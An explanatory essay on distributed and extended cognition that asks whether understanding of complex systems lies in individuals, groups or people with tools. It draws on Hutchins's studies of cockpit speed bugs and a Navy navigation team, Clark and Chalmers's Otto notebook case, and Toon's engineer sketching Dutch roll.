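# Distributed cognition and where the understanding of a complex system lies: in people, in tools or in the two together

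## What it means to understand a complex system, and who might do it

Distributed cognition is the view that people and tools can together carry out a cognitive process, such as remembering a figure or working out a ship's position, and that researchers should therefore study the group and its equipment as a whole. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins made the best-known case for it in the 1990s, with studies of navigation aboard a US Navy ship and of airline cockpits. Philosophers have since asked whether understanding, too, can belong to a group or to people together with their tools. The question matters because people depend on many systems that work even though no one person can fully explain them.

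In his 1994 book *Designing Engineers*, Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, recalls a conference at which a sociologist called Americans technologically illiterate, partly because fewer than 20 percent of them knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether he knew himself. He could picture a diaphragm that vibrates with the speaker's voice and drives a coil back and forth in a magnetic field. But a long-distance call also depends on routing rules, algorithms that suppress echo, satellites, repair crews, and the financing and regulation of the companies that share the network. *Engineers and Technological Literacy* (Newberry, 2007) reports his conclusion that no single individual knows how all the ingredients of the telephone system work together.

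The software engineer Lorin Hochstein quotes the same passage in *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), on his blog Surfing Complexity, and adds the newer case of what happens when someone types a web address and presses Enter. A full answer would range from the interrupt that the key triggers in the operating system, through the modulation scheme of the Wi-Fi signal, to the transistors in the chip. Lienhard, at the University of Houston, contrasts the manual for an older, simpler telephone, which explained exactly how the device worked, with the long instructions for a mobile phone, which cover only its functions.

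Perhaps nobody understands the telephone network. Perhaps thousands of people each understand a piece of it, and that is all the understanding there is. Or perhaps the industry as a whole, including its manuals and test equipment, understands the network even though none of its employees does. In a comment under the Surfing Complexity post, the technology strategist Simon Wardley argues that one person's ignorance of the whole chain has never been the problem. An executive who does not read code relies on managers and developers who can, so comprehension stays somewhere in the chain, or people can at least recover it. He assumes that comprehension spread over many people can substitute for comprehension in one head, but whether it can depends on what understanding is.

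### Facts, operation and the feeling of having understood

In *Where is the understanding?*, the philosopher Adam Toon imagines two people watching a Boeing 747 take off. Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, understands why planes fly. Tom does not, though he may know the shape of the wing and Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of flowing air to its pressure. He may never have connected the two, or he may see that the principle is relevant but be unable to apply it. If Barbara tells him that a difference in pressure lifts the wing, he has excellent reason to believe it, but he still cannot say what would happen if the wing were flat or if the plane tried to fly in a vacuum. A pupil who accepts every step of a proof on her teacher's word is in the same position. Members of a group can therefore pass on a fact without passing on their understanding.

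People can operate a system without understanding the principles behind it, and engineers work hard to make this possible. Newberry points out that this is what makes a product "user-friendly". Engineers also do this for each other, preferring components that are simple on the outside and complicated on the inside, which a colleague can plug in as a black box. Someone can also understand a system in theory without knowing how to fix it. Newberry, a professor of mechanical engineering, can explain in theoretical detail how most of a car's systems work, but he trusts his mechanic blindly when one of them fails.

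Doing may sometimes amount to understanding, though. Bengson (2017), in *The Unity of Understanding*, argues that skilled activity shows a genuine, practical kind of understanding. A novice and a master may both know how to play the piano or use a fretsaw, but the novice's grasp is limited, while the master can handle situations new to both of them. By that standard, a switchboard operator who can find another way to connect a call when a line fails has some practical understanding of the switchboard, and one who can only repeat a routine has none.

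Toon follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in separating the act of grasping a connection from the "Aha!" feeling that accompanies it. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues cite findings that people's sense of understanding is not a reliable guide to what they understand. Brendan Gregg, a former colleague of Hochstein's at Netflix, built job interviews around this problem. He asked deeper and deeper questions about a candidate's own field until the candidate could no longer answer, then watched whether they admitted it or bluffed.

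### Representation, accuracy and grasping

Philosophers disagree about the full theory of understanding but agree on some of its elements. In *Group Understanding*, Boyd combines three of them into a minimal conception. First, to understand why something is so, a subject must have a representation of it and of the reasons that support it. Second, the representation must be accurate. Third, the subject must grasp how the reasons relate to what they support. Boyd considers all three conditions necessary but leaves open whether they are sufficient.

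A small telephone system illustrates these conditions. HowStuffWorks' *How Telephones Work* describes a home intercom made of two telephones, a battery and a resistor. The battery drives a steady current round the loop. Speaking into one handset makes the current fluctuate, and the earpiece at the other end turns the fluctuations back into sound. Two people who pick up at the same time can talk over several miles. But the intercom cannot ring, because the battery supplies a steady current and the bell needs a 90-volt current that alternates 20 times a second.

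The owner might have a wrong representation, for example that the phones stay silent because the cable is too long. Or she might have memorised the right reason, the sentence about 90 volts, but not grasp it because she has no idea what it has to do with batteries. Grasping goes beyond holding true beliefs and is the part of understanding that lets a person see and use the connections between them. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose account Boyd quotes, describes it as a kind of cognitive control and lists six abilities, some or all of which a person who understands has.

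| Ability in Hills's account | The same ability applied to the intercom |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of a fact | A friend explains that the bell needs alternating current and the battery gives steady current, and the owner follows |
| Explain the fact in one's own words | The owner tells a child why the other phone never rings |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Told only that the loop has a battery and no alternating supply, she concludes that the bells will not ring |
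| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Told that someone has added a 90-volt alternating supply, she concludes that the bells can now ring |
| Given the fact, supply the right explanation | Told that the bells never ring, she names the missing supply and leaves the cable out of it |
| Given a similar fact, supply its explanation | Told that the modified phones ring but carry no voices, she names a flat battery as the likely cause |

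Some of these abilities are better evidence of understanding than others. Someone with a fair memory who paraphrases well can seem to explain a system in her own words without understanding it. The ability to handle altered cases is harder to fake, because the original explanation did not mention them. Several philosophers give this ability the most weight. James Woodward, for example, ties talk of "seeing" connections to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

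Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One is a look-up table of past measurements. The other computes the distance as half of *g* times the square of the time, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and ignores air friction. On a test made up of cases like those in the table, the table is right 83 percent of the time and the formula 76 percent, so a judge who counts correct answers will favour the table. But if the table holds only whole seconds, it has no answer for a fall of 2.5 seconds. The formula gives about 31 metres, because it contains the dependence of distance on time and not just instances of it.

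What Chen and colleagues call a model-based account defines understanding as having the right internal representation, while an ability-based account defines it as the performance itself. A person whose brain somehow encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who regularly misapplies it does not seem to understand it, which is a problem for the model-based account. The ability-based account has the problem that good performance can come from practising the very questions in the test. A combined definition handles both cases by requiring a largely accurate representation of the system and a grasp of how its parts depend on each other, which people show by explaining the system and answering new what-if questions.

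Philosophers disagree about how far understanding requires truth. Boyd assumes that nobody can understand something false. Others reply that science is full of helpful falsehoods, such as frictionless planes. Their opponents answer that these idealisations help only through what they get right. The formula for falling objects leaves out air resistance, but it would be odd to say for that reason alone that a physicist who uses it, and knows what it omits, doesn't understand falling.

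### What there is to understand

"Understanding the telephone network" can mean more than one thing. In another comment under Hochstein's post, an engineer recalls joining the team building the DMS-100, which he calls the first all-digital telephone switch, in 1977. The programmers expected to arrange everything in neat layers, but a century of analogue equipment prevented this. So the team borrowed a veteran telephony engineer named George. All day long, programmers went to his office, described an old device, the line that connected it and the signals that had passed so far, and asked what happened next. George thought for a bit or consulted the binders on his shelf, then told them.

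The story contains at least four things to understand. The first is a component, such as the switch's operating system, which the programmers knew well because they had written it. The second is the link between two components, such as what an old exchange does when the new switch sends it a certain sequence of signals. This was George's subject. The third is the behaviour of the whole system: whether a call gets from one end of the country to the other, and what has gone wrong when it does not. The fourth is the reasons for the design. The engineer once had to connect the digital switch to a switchboard built in 1894 for a reason that circuit theory does not cover: telephone companies did not like to retire equipment whose cost they had already written off.

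A person can understand any one of these without understanding the others. Hochstein emphasises the gap between the parts and the whole in *Synthesis is harder than analysis* and in an earlier post, *The demon of the gaps*. Software companies divide a system into components so that each engineer has to understand only one of them, plus the interfaces of its neighbours. This works well for building the system but badly when it fails through an unexpected interaction, because the engineers then need to know how the components normally fit together, and the company has organised the work so that nobody has to know this. Hochstein compares analysis and synthesis to differentiation and integration in calculus, because the slope of a curve at a point depends only on its immediate neighbourhood, while the area under it depends on the entire interval. This is a practitioner's judgement without measurements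 behind it, but the logic is sound, since a company can have an expert on every component and still have nobody who understands the whole system.

Understanding of any one object also comes in degrees. On Boyd's conception, it deepens as a subject holds more of the reasons for something and represents more of the connections between them. Chen and colleagues add a standard from the philosophy of science, that a model is deeper if it contains more basic principles. Newton's laws of motion are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because a physicist can derive Kepler's from Newton's. Few people can say much about the chemistry of the intercom's battery, so on a strict enough standard nobody understands even the intercom, while on a lax one everybody who has ever made a call understands the network. A claim that someone understands a complex system is therefore not very informative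 unless it specifies which part or aspect they understand, and how well.

### Who or what might do the understanding

Grimm sorts philosophical questions about understanding into three kinds. The first is about the object of understanding, which could be a set of statements about a thing, or a model or abstract structure that represents it. The second is about psychology, such as whether understanding is just believing the right statements or involves some other mental state. The third is about norms, such as whether understanding requires truth and whether a person can gain it by luck.

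Toon also asks who, or perhaps what, understands. Philosophers have usually taken it to be an individual, typically a scientist. But in everyday speech, people say that scientists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, now understand why fundamental particles have mass, and they need not mean that each physicist there could explain it alone. Such sentences prove little by themselves, since people also say that the market is nervous, but they do show that any answer to the question of who understands needs its own argument.

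George's office contains the main candidates for who or what understands the DMS-100. One is a person, George, with whatever is in his head. Another is George together with his binders, without which he could not give some of the answers. A third is a group, George and the programmers, who between them knew both the old signals and the new code. The last is that group with its tools and machines, including the binders, the half-finished switch and the equipment on which the team tried it out. The verdict can depend on which candidate we consider. George alone may not understand the DMS-100, and the programmers alone may not either, but it is at least worth examining whether the whole team with its equipment does.

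Three views of cognition differ on what counts as part of a cognitive process. According to distributed cognition, the programmers, George and the binders together form a system that works out what a device will do next. According to extended cognition, the binders can be part of George's own remembering. According to embedded cognition, George's thinking depends heavily on the binders but takes place only in George. Toon argues for extended understanding and Boyd for group-level understanding, and a person could accept either conclusion and reject the other.

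People now also work with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. In a typical step, the model produces a request, such as to run a test on a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

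An agent could count as a tool that someone uses or as something closer to a member of the group, and Chen and colleagues allow for both. They recommend that anyone who asks whether a system understands should first specify the system: a trained model, a model with access to tools or instructions while it runs, or a model together with the person who prompts it. (They call the model with tools an "embedded system", a term unrelated to embedded cognition.) The system can be hard to identify even for a single product, because many AI services send each query to one of several underlying models, and outsiders may be unable to tell which one answered. Chen and colleagues also note that philosophers dispute whether present AI systems have beliefs at all. One advantage of defining understanding in terms of representation is that it doesn't require settling that dispute first.

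## How a ship's navigation team and an airline cockpit compute and remember

A group with its equipment can hardly understand a complex system unless it can remember a number and work out a sum. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) set out to show that it can do both. He became interested in navigation teams in 1980, when he spent his last hours aboard a US Navy ship on its navigation bridge, after studying what the operators of its steam plant knew. When he began the project in earnest in 1984, he still meant to study the thinking of individual sailors. He decided that the cognition that mattered was spread over the team only after his first study period at sea.

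Psychologists ask how a person represents and transforms information, and how it moves through the mind. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins asks the same questions about an airliner's cockpit, treating both pilots and all their instruments as one system. One practical advantage is that an observer on the flight deck can see and hear many of the cockpit's representations directly, whereas psychologists have to infer what is in a pilot's head from behaviour. A needle, a printed card and a spoken number all carry information, and a particular setting of one of them, such as the needle at 245 knots, is a representational state. In Hutchins's account, a computation consists of representational states passing from one medium to another, as when a pilot reads a number off a card and slides a pointer to match it.

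Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) later stated two principles behind the approach in *Distributed Cognition*. The first is that the boundary of a cognitive process depends on which elements work together in it, whether or not they are inside the same skull. The second is that many kinds of event can be part of such a process, including handling an object or speaking to a colleague. Researchers who follow these principles can expect to find cognitive processes distributed across the members of a group, between people and material things, and through time, when the product of earlier work changes what people have to do later. The first principle doesn't settle where to draw the boundary, since the printer of a speed card also contributes something to a safe landing. In practice Hutchins picked a small, definite task and followed the information through it.

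### The speeds on the card

The cockpit paper describes a task that crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, perform before every landing. A wing shaped for fast flight cannot hold the plane up at low speed, so as the plane slows, the crew enlarges the wing by extending slats from its front edge and flaps from its rear edge. Each wing configuration has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a safe margin above the speed at which the wing stalls and the plane drops. The timing has to be fairly exact, because fast air puts a heavy load on slats and flaps that are extended too early. The crew also needs a landing speed high enough for control in the air and low enough for braking on the runway. All these speeds depend on the plane's weight.

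One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display on the instrument panel, which is 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. A booklet in the cockpit has a card for roughly every 2,000 pounds, so the pilot turns to the card for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it.

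| Wing configuration | Speed on the card, in knots | Sliding pointer at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps retracted | 227 | Yes |
| Slats extended, no flaps | 177 | Yes |
| Flaps at 11 degrees | 155 | No |
| Flaps at 15 degrees | 152 | Yes |
| Flaps at 28 degrees | 142 | No |
| Flaps at 40 degrees | 137 | No |
| Landing with flaps at 28 degrees | 132 | No |
| Landing with flaps at 40 degrees | 128 | Yes |

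Nobody in the cockpit calculates these numbers. The weight and its speeds are on the same card, so a pilot who has found the right weight has also found the right speeds. The open card also records which weight the crew settled on, and either pilot can check it against the weight display a few inches above.

The pilot who is not flying then reads the speeds aloud, and the other repeats them. Each pilot's airspeed dial has four small pointers, called speed bugs, that slide round the rim, and the pilots set them to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The same information is now on the card and on two dials. Reading the speeds aloud reaches a colleague whose eyes are busy, but the spoken numbers don't last. The pointers stay in place through interruptions that might make someone forget a number.

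Ten or fifteen minutes later the plane begins to slow, and the needle on each dial moves anticlockwise towards the pointer at 227. As the needle nears the pointer, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting by name. The other pilot checks that the speed is right for it and moves a handle to the label that matches the call, and the slats extend. The crew repeats this at lower speeds until the wing has its landing shape. Hutchins watched from the cockpit on more than 100 flights and says he never saw a crew fail to compute and set the speeds.

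### Why the pointers do not help the pilots remember

Hutchins thinks the speed bugs give the pilot a different job, one that calls for much less memory. Other writers on cockpits had called the bugs a memory aid, a natural description but in his view an inaccurate one, because the pilot's memory is no better than before. Without the bugs, a pilot would have to remember that 177 goes with a certain wing setting, read the needle as a number and compare the two. With them, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is near a mark, because the bug's position records the 177. The pilot still has to remember which bug goes with which wing setting, since the dial's rim doesn't show it.

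A fifth pointer, called the salmon bug because it is orange, marks the target speed inside the dial. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying must call out whenever the plane is more than five knots off target. The pilot can work this out by subtracting. If the target is 128 and the needle is at 134, the plane is six knots above the target. But the base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide on that part of the scale, so with a target of 128 it covers roughly 123 to 133. The pilot can therefore see whether the speed is within the limit by looking at whether the needle points at the bug, without subtracting.

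Pilots found this use for the bug's width, and nobody seems to have designed the bug for it. The engineer who wrote the specification for the Boeing 757 and 767 airspeed indicator told Hutchins that the specification fixed the width of the pointer's tip but not of its base. The draughtsmen made the base just narrow enough to fit between two large marks on the scale, so it was easy to find and never hid more than one of them.

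Engineers can also remove such features by accident. According to Hollan and colleagues, when manufacturers replaced round airspeed dials with digital strips, they took away the spatial cues that pilots had been using. The Boeing 737-700, which had the newest cockpit when Hollan and colleagues wrote, went back to a picture of the old dial on a screen. They blame the loss of the cues on a lack of research into how pilots used the instrument. Pilots seldom thought of the speed as a number, so a display that shows the number clearly can still be worse.

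Hutchins calls this process the cockpit's memory because the system creates representational states, saves them and later uses them to organise what it does. By that definition, the cockpit clearly has a memory. His claim that adding speed bugs does nothing to the pilots' own memory is more contentious. It sits slightly at odds with his observation that reading, speaking and setting the speeds gives both pilots plenty of rehearsal, which could well leave the numbers in their heads. Hutchins did not test what the pilots could recall, and he admits that he cannot tell how good or lasting their memories of the speeds are. His account is also stylised, drawn from an operations manual and informed by his flights, because he thought real transcripts would bury a lay reader in technical detail. He has good grounds for saying that the cockpit would keep its speeds even if both pilots forgot the numbers,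 but it would take an experiment to find out whether they do forget them.

### From a lighthouse to a pencil mark

The cockpit has to keep a few numbers available for half an hour, while a ship's navigation team has to produce a new result every few minutes. On the open sea, one sailor can usually navigate alone. Near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations can be too much for one person, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*, and a team takes over.

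The team works with bearings, which are the directions of landmarks from the ship, measured in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 90 degrees, it is due east of the ship, so the ship is somewhere on the line that runs due west from the lighthouse. A bearing on a second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross.

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, describe navigation aboard the USS Palau, his pseudonym for a helicopter carrier. A team of up to ten people repeats what Hutchins calls the fix cycle about every three minutes, using three landmarks chosen beforehand. At a signal over the intercom, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, find the landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight that also shows a bearing scale from the gyrocompass, an electrically driven compass that points to true north.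 They report each bearing over the intercom as a three-digit number. On the bridge, a recorder logs the numbers and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each angle on a protractor-like tool called a hoey, lays the tool on the chart and draws a line. The three lines form a small triangle, and the ship is inside it. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water so the team can compare it with the chart.

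The direction of a lighthouse becomes a reading on a scale, then spoken digits, written digits, the angle of a plastic arm and finally a pencil line. None of these steps is difficult. The sailor at the alidade doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the lighthouse. Bazerman adds that senior members may understand everybody's job, but that nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment. A navigator can understand how the process works and still rely entirely on the log and the chart to know its current state.

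Hutchins compares the Navy's methods with those of Micronesian sailors, who cross open ocean without charts or instruments by tracking how islands off their route seem to move against the points where stars rise and set. Borrowing a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, he says that both traditions solve the same computational problem but represent it differently and carry out the computation by different means. This supports his case because it suggests that the Navy's procedure owes its form to the history of charts and instruments, most of which a psychologist would miss by testing only what the Navy sailors could do in their heads.

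### The Palau loses its gyrocompass

Hutchins opens *Cognition in the Wild* with the Palau returning home after several days at sea. It was moving at about 10 knots through the narrow channel at the entrance to San Diego harbour when its steam plant failed, and the crew lost power and steering. The failure also disabled the gyrocompass. The navigation manual chapter *Compasses* gives such failures as one reason large ships keep a magnetic compass in reserve.

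The magnetic compass could not simply take the gyrocompass's place. Without the gyrocompass, the sailors at the alidades could measure only relative bearings, which are angles clockwise from the ship's bow. The plotter needed true bearings, which are angles from true north. To get from one to the other, the team had to do a sum for every landmark:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

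The compass heading is the direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism and changes with the heading. Variation is the local angle between magnetic north and true north. Navigators add each correction if it is east and subtract it if it is west, and they subtract 360 degrees whenever the total exceeds 360.

As a made-up example, suppose a tower lies 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass heading is 300 degrees, the deviation is 2 degrees east and the variation is 14 degrees east. The true bearing is 40 + 300 + 2 + 14 = 356 degrees, so the tower is almost due north. A sailor who forgot the variation would get 342 degrees. If the tower were one nautical mile away, the line on the chart would miss the ship's real position by about 450 metres, a large error in a harbour channel.

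The order in which the team adds the terms doesn't change the total, but it does change the amount of work. If the team starts from the relative bearing each time, it needs three additions for each landmark and nine for a fix. But the other three terms depend only on the ship and where it is. If somebody first adds 300 + 2 + 14 to get 316, the ship's true heading, each relative bearing needs just one more addition. As long as the ship holds its course during the sightings, a fix then takes five additions instead of nine. One person can also work out the heading before the bearings arrive, while another waits for them over the intercom.

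The team reasoned this way only after a search in which it tried 13 different orderings of the terms, according to UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a course guide to the chapter on the incident. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, calls the search rather chaotic, but it ended in a stable arrangement that, in retrospect, looks like one a good designer would have chosen. He grants that team members consciously thought out some parts of it, but argues that the division of the mental arithmetic arose as individuals adapted to what each saw as the demands of his own task.

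For example, a sailor who has the compass heading and is waiting for a bearing might add the corrections to pass the time. His colleague would then receive a partial sum, have less left to add and begin to expect the number in that form. The two would then have a new procedure that neither had proposed. The course guide also connects the way the team organised its sum with the data that were available, and a sailor would naturally start with a term he already had.

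Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. His evidence, audio recordings of the event, supports part of this. The recordings can show what the sailors agreed aloud and in what order they added things, but they are a poorer guide to what somebody may have worked out silently, and they cover a single incident on a single ship. "Discovered" is also a strong word. It is more cautious to say that the arrangement was working, and had become stable, before anyone on the team could have described it. This is enough to show that a team can compute in a way that none of its members designed.

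### How a crew catches its own mistakes

Errors can arise in many places in a system made of many people and instruments. Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error within them. Hardly any of these errors were visible from outside, because the teams caught virtually all of them. Seifert and Hutchins give no counts, but they explain in some detail how the teams did this.

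The geometry helps the team catch errors. Two bearings are enough to fix a position, but the team takes three and draws each as a line on the chart. If all three are right, the lines form a small triangle, but one wrong bearing makes it larger, and the plotter sees this at once.

Novice sailors start by taking bearings, then move on to recording and later to plotting, which is the same path the information follows. Whoever receives a faulty number has therefore usually held the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. The University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes that the stations are also close together, which lets senior sailors oversee the others. In an earlier chapter, summarised in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, Hutchins argues that this spread of knowledge keeps the team working when one of its components fails.

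Seifert and Hutchins describe how one novice's error was corrected. At noon, with the ship due west of a harbour, someone asked the novice how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four such lengths from the harbour entrance. An experienced quartermaster objected that a ship which sailed out to that point could not be back in time. If the ship was already an hour out, it would need three more hours to reach the novice's mark and four to return, arriving at 1900. The right method is to set aside the hour it takes to get home from the present position and split the remaining three, so that the ship sails west for another hour and a half and then turns round. To correct the novice, the quartermaster had to know this method and also recognise which easier problem the novice had solved by mistake.

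Cockpits have similar checks. Both pilots have the same training, and each compares the pointers on both dials with the card. One pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle. This rule probably arose so that the pilot flying could keep both hands on the controls, but Hutchins points out that it also gives the second pilot a chance to notice that the speed is wrong.

Protecting against errors in this way has drawbacks. A sailor who can overhear everyone's work learns from their mistakes but is also more easily distracted. Heavy workload causes more errors and leaves people less attention for spotting them. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the work but takes no part in it, which leaves one fewer expert to do the computation. Many sailors at the alidade treat a bearing as three digits and do not think about the direction it stands for, so they miss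 absurd readings that they could have caught. A display that reminds them of the direction could help, but it may also make them more likely to see the reading they expect. Seifert and Hutchins know of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

Overlapping checks also protect less well against errors with a common source. The speeds on the card, in the pilots' calls and on both dials all come from one reading of the weight. If the weight display is wrong, the speeds will all match but be wrong. A pilot with enough experience might still catch the error by noticing that 128 knots is suspiciously slow for so full a plane.

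### From remembering to understanding

In the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, the sociologist Bruno Latour takes the central lesson of these studies to be that cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals. Hutchins is more careful, saying that he makes no special commitment about the computations inside people's heads, except that they form part of a larger computation. The cockpit paper likewise says that what the pilots know still matters.

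Remembering and computing also aren't enough for understanding, which requires grasping as well as accurate representations. The cockpit has the representations, but its booklet of speed cards is no more help with new what-if questions than Chen and colleagues' table of falling distances. A pilot could turn to the next card if the plane were 2,000 pounds heavier, but the card lists no landing speed for a plane whose slats fail to extend. A pilot who knows why a smaller wing stalls sooner can at least work out that the plane will have to land faster. In this example the pilot does the grasping, even though the cockpit remembers the speeds.

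The Palau is a harder case because its team met a situation that its routine did not cover and found a good way to deal with it, which looks like the flexibility people show when they understand something. On Hutchins's account, though, no representation of the team's overall activity guided the change. The sailors understood a good deal about bearings and compasses, but if he is right, the new division of labour worked for a while without anyone, or anything on the bridge, representing it. A team can therefore adapt intelligently without understanding its own organisation, and anyone who credits it with understanding, as some philosophers do, needs evidence beyond its success.

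## Whether tools can be part of a person's understanding

In the landing example, the instruments record the speeds and the pilot understands them. The division is less clear when someone works out a problem on paper. An engineer may see how two principles connect only while she is drawing them, which makes it hard to say whether the drawing helps her understand or is part of her understanding. Most of the debate about such cases goes back to an argument in *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), who listed their names in order of how strongly they believed its main thesis.

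### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head and about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place. If a future player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, we would probably count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and the button does the same work.

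This comparison is based on the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a cognitive process if it does a job that we would, without hesitation, call part of that process if it were done inside the head.

As the philosopher Gertler points out, the argument has two components, and the more contentious one is about beliefs. It concerns Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. The argument then runs as follows:

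1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of what it does: it is there when the person needs it, and it guides what she does.
3. The entry in the notebook does the same for Otto.
4. The fact that the entry is outside Otto's skin is no reason in itself to treat it differently.
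5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street, even before he opened the notebook.

One obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address itself when he looks. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and therefore walks there. This shows that we need to know what is in the notebook to predict where its owner will go, but not that the entry is a belief, since someone who thinks Twin Otto merely trusts his notebook would predict the same walk. The argument therefore depends a good deal on which explanation is simpler.

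Clark and Chalmers consider the other differences between Otto and Inga shallow. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower, but Inga's memory is also unavailable at times, such as when she is asleep. Otto takes longer to find the address, but people who are slow to remember things still have beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers count only some of the information a person could look up as part of what the person believes. They think Otto's case is clear because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically endorses what he finds. Later writers call these the conditions of "trust and glue". Otto also endorsed each entry in the past, which is why he wrote it down, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires this, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail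 to meet several of these conditions, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

### Barbara draws a Dutch roll

Otto's case concerns a single fact, but understanding also requires grasping. Toon therefore thinks extended understanding needs its own argument, which he makes using Barbara, the aeronautical engineer, and Tom, who doesn't understand why planes fly. This time Tom asks her about Dutch roll, a swaying motion of planes in turbulence, apparently named after the rhythm of Dutch skaters. If a gust swings the plane's nose to the left, the right wing moves forward faster and gains lift, so the plane rolls to the left. The nose then swings back too far, and the same happens on the other side. The equations for this motion fill a page of the notes for an MIT graduate course.

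Barbara remembers the principles and the relevant facts about the plane, but she cannot connect them in her head. So she writes down some simplified equations and sketches a tilted plane. She draws arrows around the wings to show how it will move, then sketches it again a moment later. If a term in an equation hardly matters, she crosses it out. By the end she can explain the Dutch roll. When Tom asks what would happen if the wings were swept back like a military jet's, she can work that out too, though again only on paper. (A swept wing that swings forward also meets the air more squarely, which gives it still more lift, so she should expect a stronger roll.)

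Toon concludes that Barbara understands Dutch roll, and that her grasping takes place partly on the paper. He doesn't require her to keep the sketch or even carry a pen. Someone who multiplies long numbers on paper can use a new sheet each time and throw it away, because the method stays the same. Likewise, Barbara can put together a temporary system of brain, hand and paper almost anywhere, whenever she needs one.

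Barbara is invented, and Toon grants that only empirical work could show whether real scientists resemble her. But her case is plausible, because few people can multiply 567 by 843 in their heads, and the equations of a Dutch roll are much harder.

### Is the understanding really on the paper?

One objection is that Barbara is only following a procedure, which people can do without understanding. Toon replies that someone who follows instructions blindly gets stuck when the situation changes, whereas Barbara can deal with the swept wings. A person can also learn a procedure by heart and follow it without paper, and that would not be understanding either. This is a good reply if Tom's questions are new enough. A routine for solving the equations might let Barbara put in a different wing angle without thinking, but it won't be enough if she has to decide which terms still matter for the new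 wing. The reply shows that Barbara understands when she has paper, but not yet that the paper is part of what does the understanding.

Barbara may have already seen the answer in her head and be drawing the sketch only to show Tom. Toon answers that this objection ignores how paper helps in tasks like long multiplication, where people use it to break one hard problem into many easy ones, not to record a solution they already have. Barbara is also an invented example, and Toon has stipulated that she cannot connect the principles without drawing, so her sketch must do more than communicate. With a real engineer, we would have to test this, for example by seeing whether she still draws when she is alone.

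A related suggestion is that Barbara has forgotten the explanation and is rediscovering it, so the paper is part of her inquiry rather than her understanding. Toon thinks this reasoning would also rule out ordinary cases of understanding. If Tom asks why planes fly at all, Barbara may have to think for a moment and picture a wing before she answers, and nobody would say that she didn't understand why until then. Toon admits that needing half an hour of hard thought would count against her having understood, but it would do so whether or not she used paper.

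The objection that the paper merely triggers an inner grasp is harder to answer. On this view, Barbara begins with a disposition to understand Dutch roll. Drawing brings the disposition out, as oxygen lets a match burn, and when she has finished, the grasp is entirely in her head and she can throw the paper away. Toon asks why we should assume that she copies the drawing into her head. That is a fair question, but his opponent can equally ask why we should assume that she doesn't. Toon also argues that the objection contradicts the main claim of the research he relies on, that inner and outer processes often work together. But someone can accept that they work together while Barbara draws and still think that the resulting understanding is in her head.

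A useful test would be to take the paper away once Barbara has finished and ask her about a plane with a larger tail fin. If she can answer, some of the understanding is now in her head, at least for the time being. If she needs the paper back, Toon's description fits her better. Real people probably fall somewhere in between, since drawing something is also a good way to learn it.

The last objection is that if tools can be part of understanding, people may seem to understand too much. Suppose Tom is sitting at his computer with the web address of MIT's aeronautics course. All the information is within his reach, and with enough time he might well work through the course and come to grasp it. It may then seem that he already understands Dutch roll. Toon replies with only what he calls rough and ready considerations. Extended understanding must be at least as demanding as extended belief,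 so the course would have to meet the conditions on Otto's notebook. Tom can't easily find the relevant part of the course, and he may not accept everything in it without question. He would also be slow and hesitant, which makes us less willing to say that he understands.

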